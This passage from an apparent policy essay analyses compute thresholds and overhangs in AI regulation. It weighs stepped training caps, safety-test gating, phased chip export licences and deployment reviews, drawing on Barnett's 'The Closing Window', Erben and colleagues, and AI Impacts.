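The two-year hardware freeze from the first section would cause a different problem for each kind of threshold. Suppose the largest run stays at 10^26 FLOP, the legal threshold stays at 10^25 and algorithms improve ninefold. By the end of the freeze, a developer could stay below the threshold and still match a model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, nearly as much as the largest run.

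Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the compute threshold twice a year and allowing for a doubling of training compute between reviews. If the hardware returns and training compute jumps 16-fold between reviews, the threshold would be eight times too low, and the regulator would have many more models to examine than it had planned for.

They also suggest a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as a tenth of the largest known run. This could fail in the opposite direction. If one developer used all the new hardware for a run of 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 1.6 × 10^26. A competitor's model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 would then be exempt from the extra duties, even though it was larger than any model from before the jump. Basing the threshold on the trend across several leading developers, also proposed in the study, would reduce this problem.

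A training threshold also misses a jump in deployment, because running more copies of a model doesn't increase its training compute. The Commission can consider a model's reach when it classifies models individually, but the internal note on its 2026 priorities listed the criteria for those decisions among the matters to set aside.

### *The Closing Window*

*The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, considers what happens if governments later decide they must stop or slow AI development. Its author, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also compiled the catalogue of 36 innovations discussed earlier. The paper assumes an international agreement that bans training runs above a set amount of compute. Governments would move all larger clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes the limit easier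 to evade. Companies could keep running existing models.

Better algorithms weaken this arrangement in two stages. First, developers can train a dangerous model with less compute than the limit, so governments have to lower the limit. Later, developers can train the same model on a cluster so small that nobody monitors it. Lowering the limit further then helps only if inspectors also find and monitor the small clusters. If one consumer GPU were eventually enough, the approach would probably become unworkable.

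Distributed training could bring the second stage forward. It uses many separate clusters, each of which may be small enough to be legal, to train one model over long-distance connections. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or having internet providers look for suspicious traffic patterns, though a skilled developer might be able to disguise the traffic.

The paper focuses on training because inference, which needs far fewer chips, is much harder to control. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer can't prove to a rival country that every copy is gone, because the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips.

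The paper makes five groups of recommendations. Governments should:

- find out where AI chips are, require new chips to report their location, and steer small buyers towards renting chips in large data centres;
- keep chip production concentrated in a few places, partly through export controls on manufacturing equipment;
- pay for technology that can distinguish training from inference and withstand tampering by a state;
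- require developers to report their models' capabilities, their safety incidents and their stocks of hardware, and protect employees who expose violations;
- begin exchanging information with rivals, above all between the United States and China.

None of this would stop AI development now. Barnett argues for acting early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and because some changes, such as the discovery of better algorithms, are almost impossible to reverse.

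The argument is convincing about the direction of change, but it can't be used to predict a date. With efficiency gains of 3-fold to 60-fold a year, a limit could weaken tenfold in anywhere from seven months to about two years. The argument also assumes that a given model stays about equally dangerous. Erben and colleagues point out that a model may become less risky as society adapts and defenders get better AI. That seems more likely for software flaws, which defenders can find and fix with similar models, than for biological weapons.

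Strict enforcement could also create a new overhang. According to the paper, states that don't trust the monitoring could disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states check that the chips are off. The agreement would then create dark GPUs, which a government that left it could reconnect much faster than it could build new ones.

### Ending scarcity in steps

Governments could use at least four methods to spread out the release when a cap or shortage ends.

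| Method | Who could enforce it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a training cap in steps | National regulators with help from cloud companies, or inspectors under a treaty | Chips, running time and efficiency for each large run |
| Make each step depend on safety tests | A regulator, or independent evaluators inside the developers | Test results for the strongest model trained under the current cap |
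| Phase export licences | The exporting government | Where the chips are and who uses them |
| Review large increases in deployment | A market regulator such as the European Commission | Usage, incidents and misuse at the present scale |

#### Raising a cap in steps

AI Impacts recommends raising a ceiling gradually rather than ending it on a set date. After the two-year freeze, for example, a regulator could let training compute double every three months. Compute would then grow 16-fold a year and return to its old trend after eight doublings, or two years. By the first section's measure, each doubling equals a little over three months of normal progress, while an immediate return to trend would bring 13 months' worth at once.

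To enforce this, the regulator has to measure training compute fairly accurately. It can multiply the number of chips by their speed, running time and efficiency, or it can count six operations per active parameter per token. Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both. The two methods agree well when all the details are known, but they can differ by up to a factor of two when someone has to guess some of them. A factor of two is a whole step in this schedule, so a developer that hid the details could get one step ahead.

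Regulators don't yet have strong ways to check developers' declarations about compute use. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) criticizes the EU's reliance on such declarations for its most demanding duties and calls for the capacity to verify compute use.

A stepped cap could also fail because it limits only compute. The first large run after each step could use every method found during the freeze, so capability might rise faster than expected from the schedule. A cap in one country also covers only that country's companies. AI Impacts warns that very strict US rules might lead companies to leave, or make both the companies and the rules irrelevant.

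#### Tying each step to safety tests

A cap that rises on fixed dates will rise however dangerous the latest models are. Barnett mentions a system in which a developer receives a compute budget and gets a new one only after an audit shows that it has not used the old one for prohibited work. A government could add safety tests to the audit, so the cap would rise only after the best existing models had passed them.

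The EU has some of the necessary powers. Its AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the developer's answers are insufficient. But checking a finished model is a much weaker power than approving the next training run, and quarterly decisions would need many more staff. Independent evaluators could do part of the work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that Amodei called in September for third-party evaluators and for an exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety.

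The weakest part of this method is using tests of today's model to predict whether one trained with twice as much compute will be safe. This is hardest when developers have new methods that work better at scale. *The Closing Window* also says that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and are difficult to convert into levels of risk. Small steps help because a bad prediction then does less damage. There may also be strong political pressure to pass a model if a whole industry is waiting for the result.

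#### Phasing export licences

The US government already decides which chips its companies may sell to China, so it could release them in batches. It would need to know that the chips had gone to the approved buyer and stayed there. *The Closing Window* proposes location checks that would help, but the scheme would not cover smuggled chips or Chinese-made ones. The importing government can also refuse the chips, as Beijing did when it blocked the H20.

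Phasing chip deliveries would delay the largest training runs by a few months, based on the earlier example of 20,000 chips for DeepSeek. If all the chips arrived at once, DeepSeek could do a run of 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP in two months. If it received 5,000 every three months and used each batch immediately, the same run would take about five and a half months. It could still repeat V4-Pro's pretraining with the first batch in about two months. A longer delay would require much smaller batches.

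A government could first license chips like the H20, which are good for inference but slow for training. It could also let foreign companies rent chips in monitored data centres. Renting is easier to reverse than exporting because the owner can end the lease, while the government can hardly get back a chip that has crossed the border.

Phased licences also do little to slow the development of new methods. Barnett argues that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states already have enough hardware for most experiments. This is less certain now that experiments are getting larger, but to the extent that it holds, releasing chips more slowly gives unused methods more time to accumulate.

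#### Reviewing deployment

A developer can start using new chips to serve an existing model within days, so a rule about training would come too late. A regulator could instead require a review before a company increased a model's use, say, fourfold within three months. The company would have to report how many tokens the model processes and what misuse and accidents have occurred. The Commission's power to restrict access to a model could help enforce such a rule, but neither the EU's 10^25 threshold nor California's definition depends on how widely a company deploys a model.

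The rule would often stop harmless growth. V4.1-Flash's use on OpenRouter quadrupled in two months, apparently because the model was cheap and useful. The regulator could not easily have slowed this, because DeepSeek publishes its models and other companies can run them. A rule limited to sales would also miss the copies a developer runs for its own research, which are most likely to speed up AI progress. To catch those, a regulator would need to see how developers divide their chips between customers, experiments and internal agents.

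### The dispute over scarcity

Some people would rather prevent a stock from building up by making compute plentiful early, the policy that Altman's argument about overhang suggests. Erben and colleagues offer some support for this, since they find that the industry has tended to put efficiency gains into larger models instead of spending less on compute. So new methods probably don't wait long for a large run when chips are plentiful.

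But expansion would make later limits harder to enforce. More chips would end up in more places, and AI Impacts notes that monitoring training runs above a given size gets harder as the world's total compute grows. A government that expanded compute early and later changed its mind would have to find those chips first. Governments also can't expand compute immediately, because factories and power stations take a long time to build.

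Others want to keep compute scarce to gain time for safety research and regulation. *The Closing Window* argues for preserving the option to do this, and Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down. He has a commercial interest in how his competitors are regulated. Constantin points out that much of what he asked for had been EU law since August 2025.

According to AI Impacts, a policy clearly does not create an overhang if it makes compute more expensive or slows the spread of ideas. A permanent tax on AI chips, for instance, would reduce the number that companies buy, whereas a temporary cap on training would let them keep buying chips while they wait for the cap to end. AI Impacts also argues that safety researchers gain most from extra time shortly before AI becomes very dangerous, when the models they can study are most like the dangerous ones. A cap that ended in a burst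 of progress would leave them little of that time.

One argument against special rules is that the measured stocks of hidden progress are small. The delay in powering up chips may have hidden about three months of growth in compute, and DeepSeek's unused methods seemed to be worth about four months, so ordinary notification might be enough. Erben and colleagues think a developer could notify regulators three to four weeks before a large run, and such runs usually take two to four months. A regulator would therefore have about three to five months' warning before the model was finished, even if the chips had arrived all at once.

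The sceptics' case is strong for shortages of chips and electricity, which usually end one site or shipment at a time. A government that added a stepped cap during such a shortage would be imposing a new restriction to prevent a fairly small jump. The case is much weaker for legal caps and export bans, because a court or a new government can lift them for everyone on the same day. Lawmakers control how these restrictions end, and AI Impacts advises them to decide what will follow a ceiling when they first impose it. Writing a schedule at that stage takes little extra work, though a court that struck down the cap would probably strike down the schedule too.
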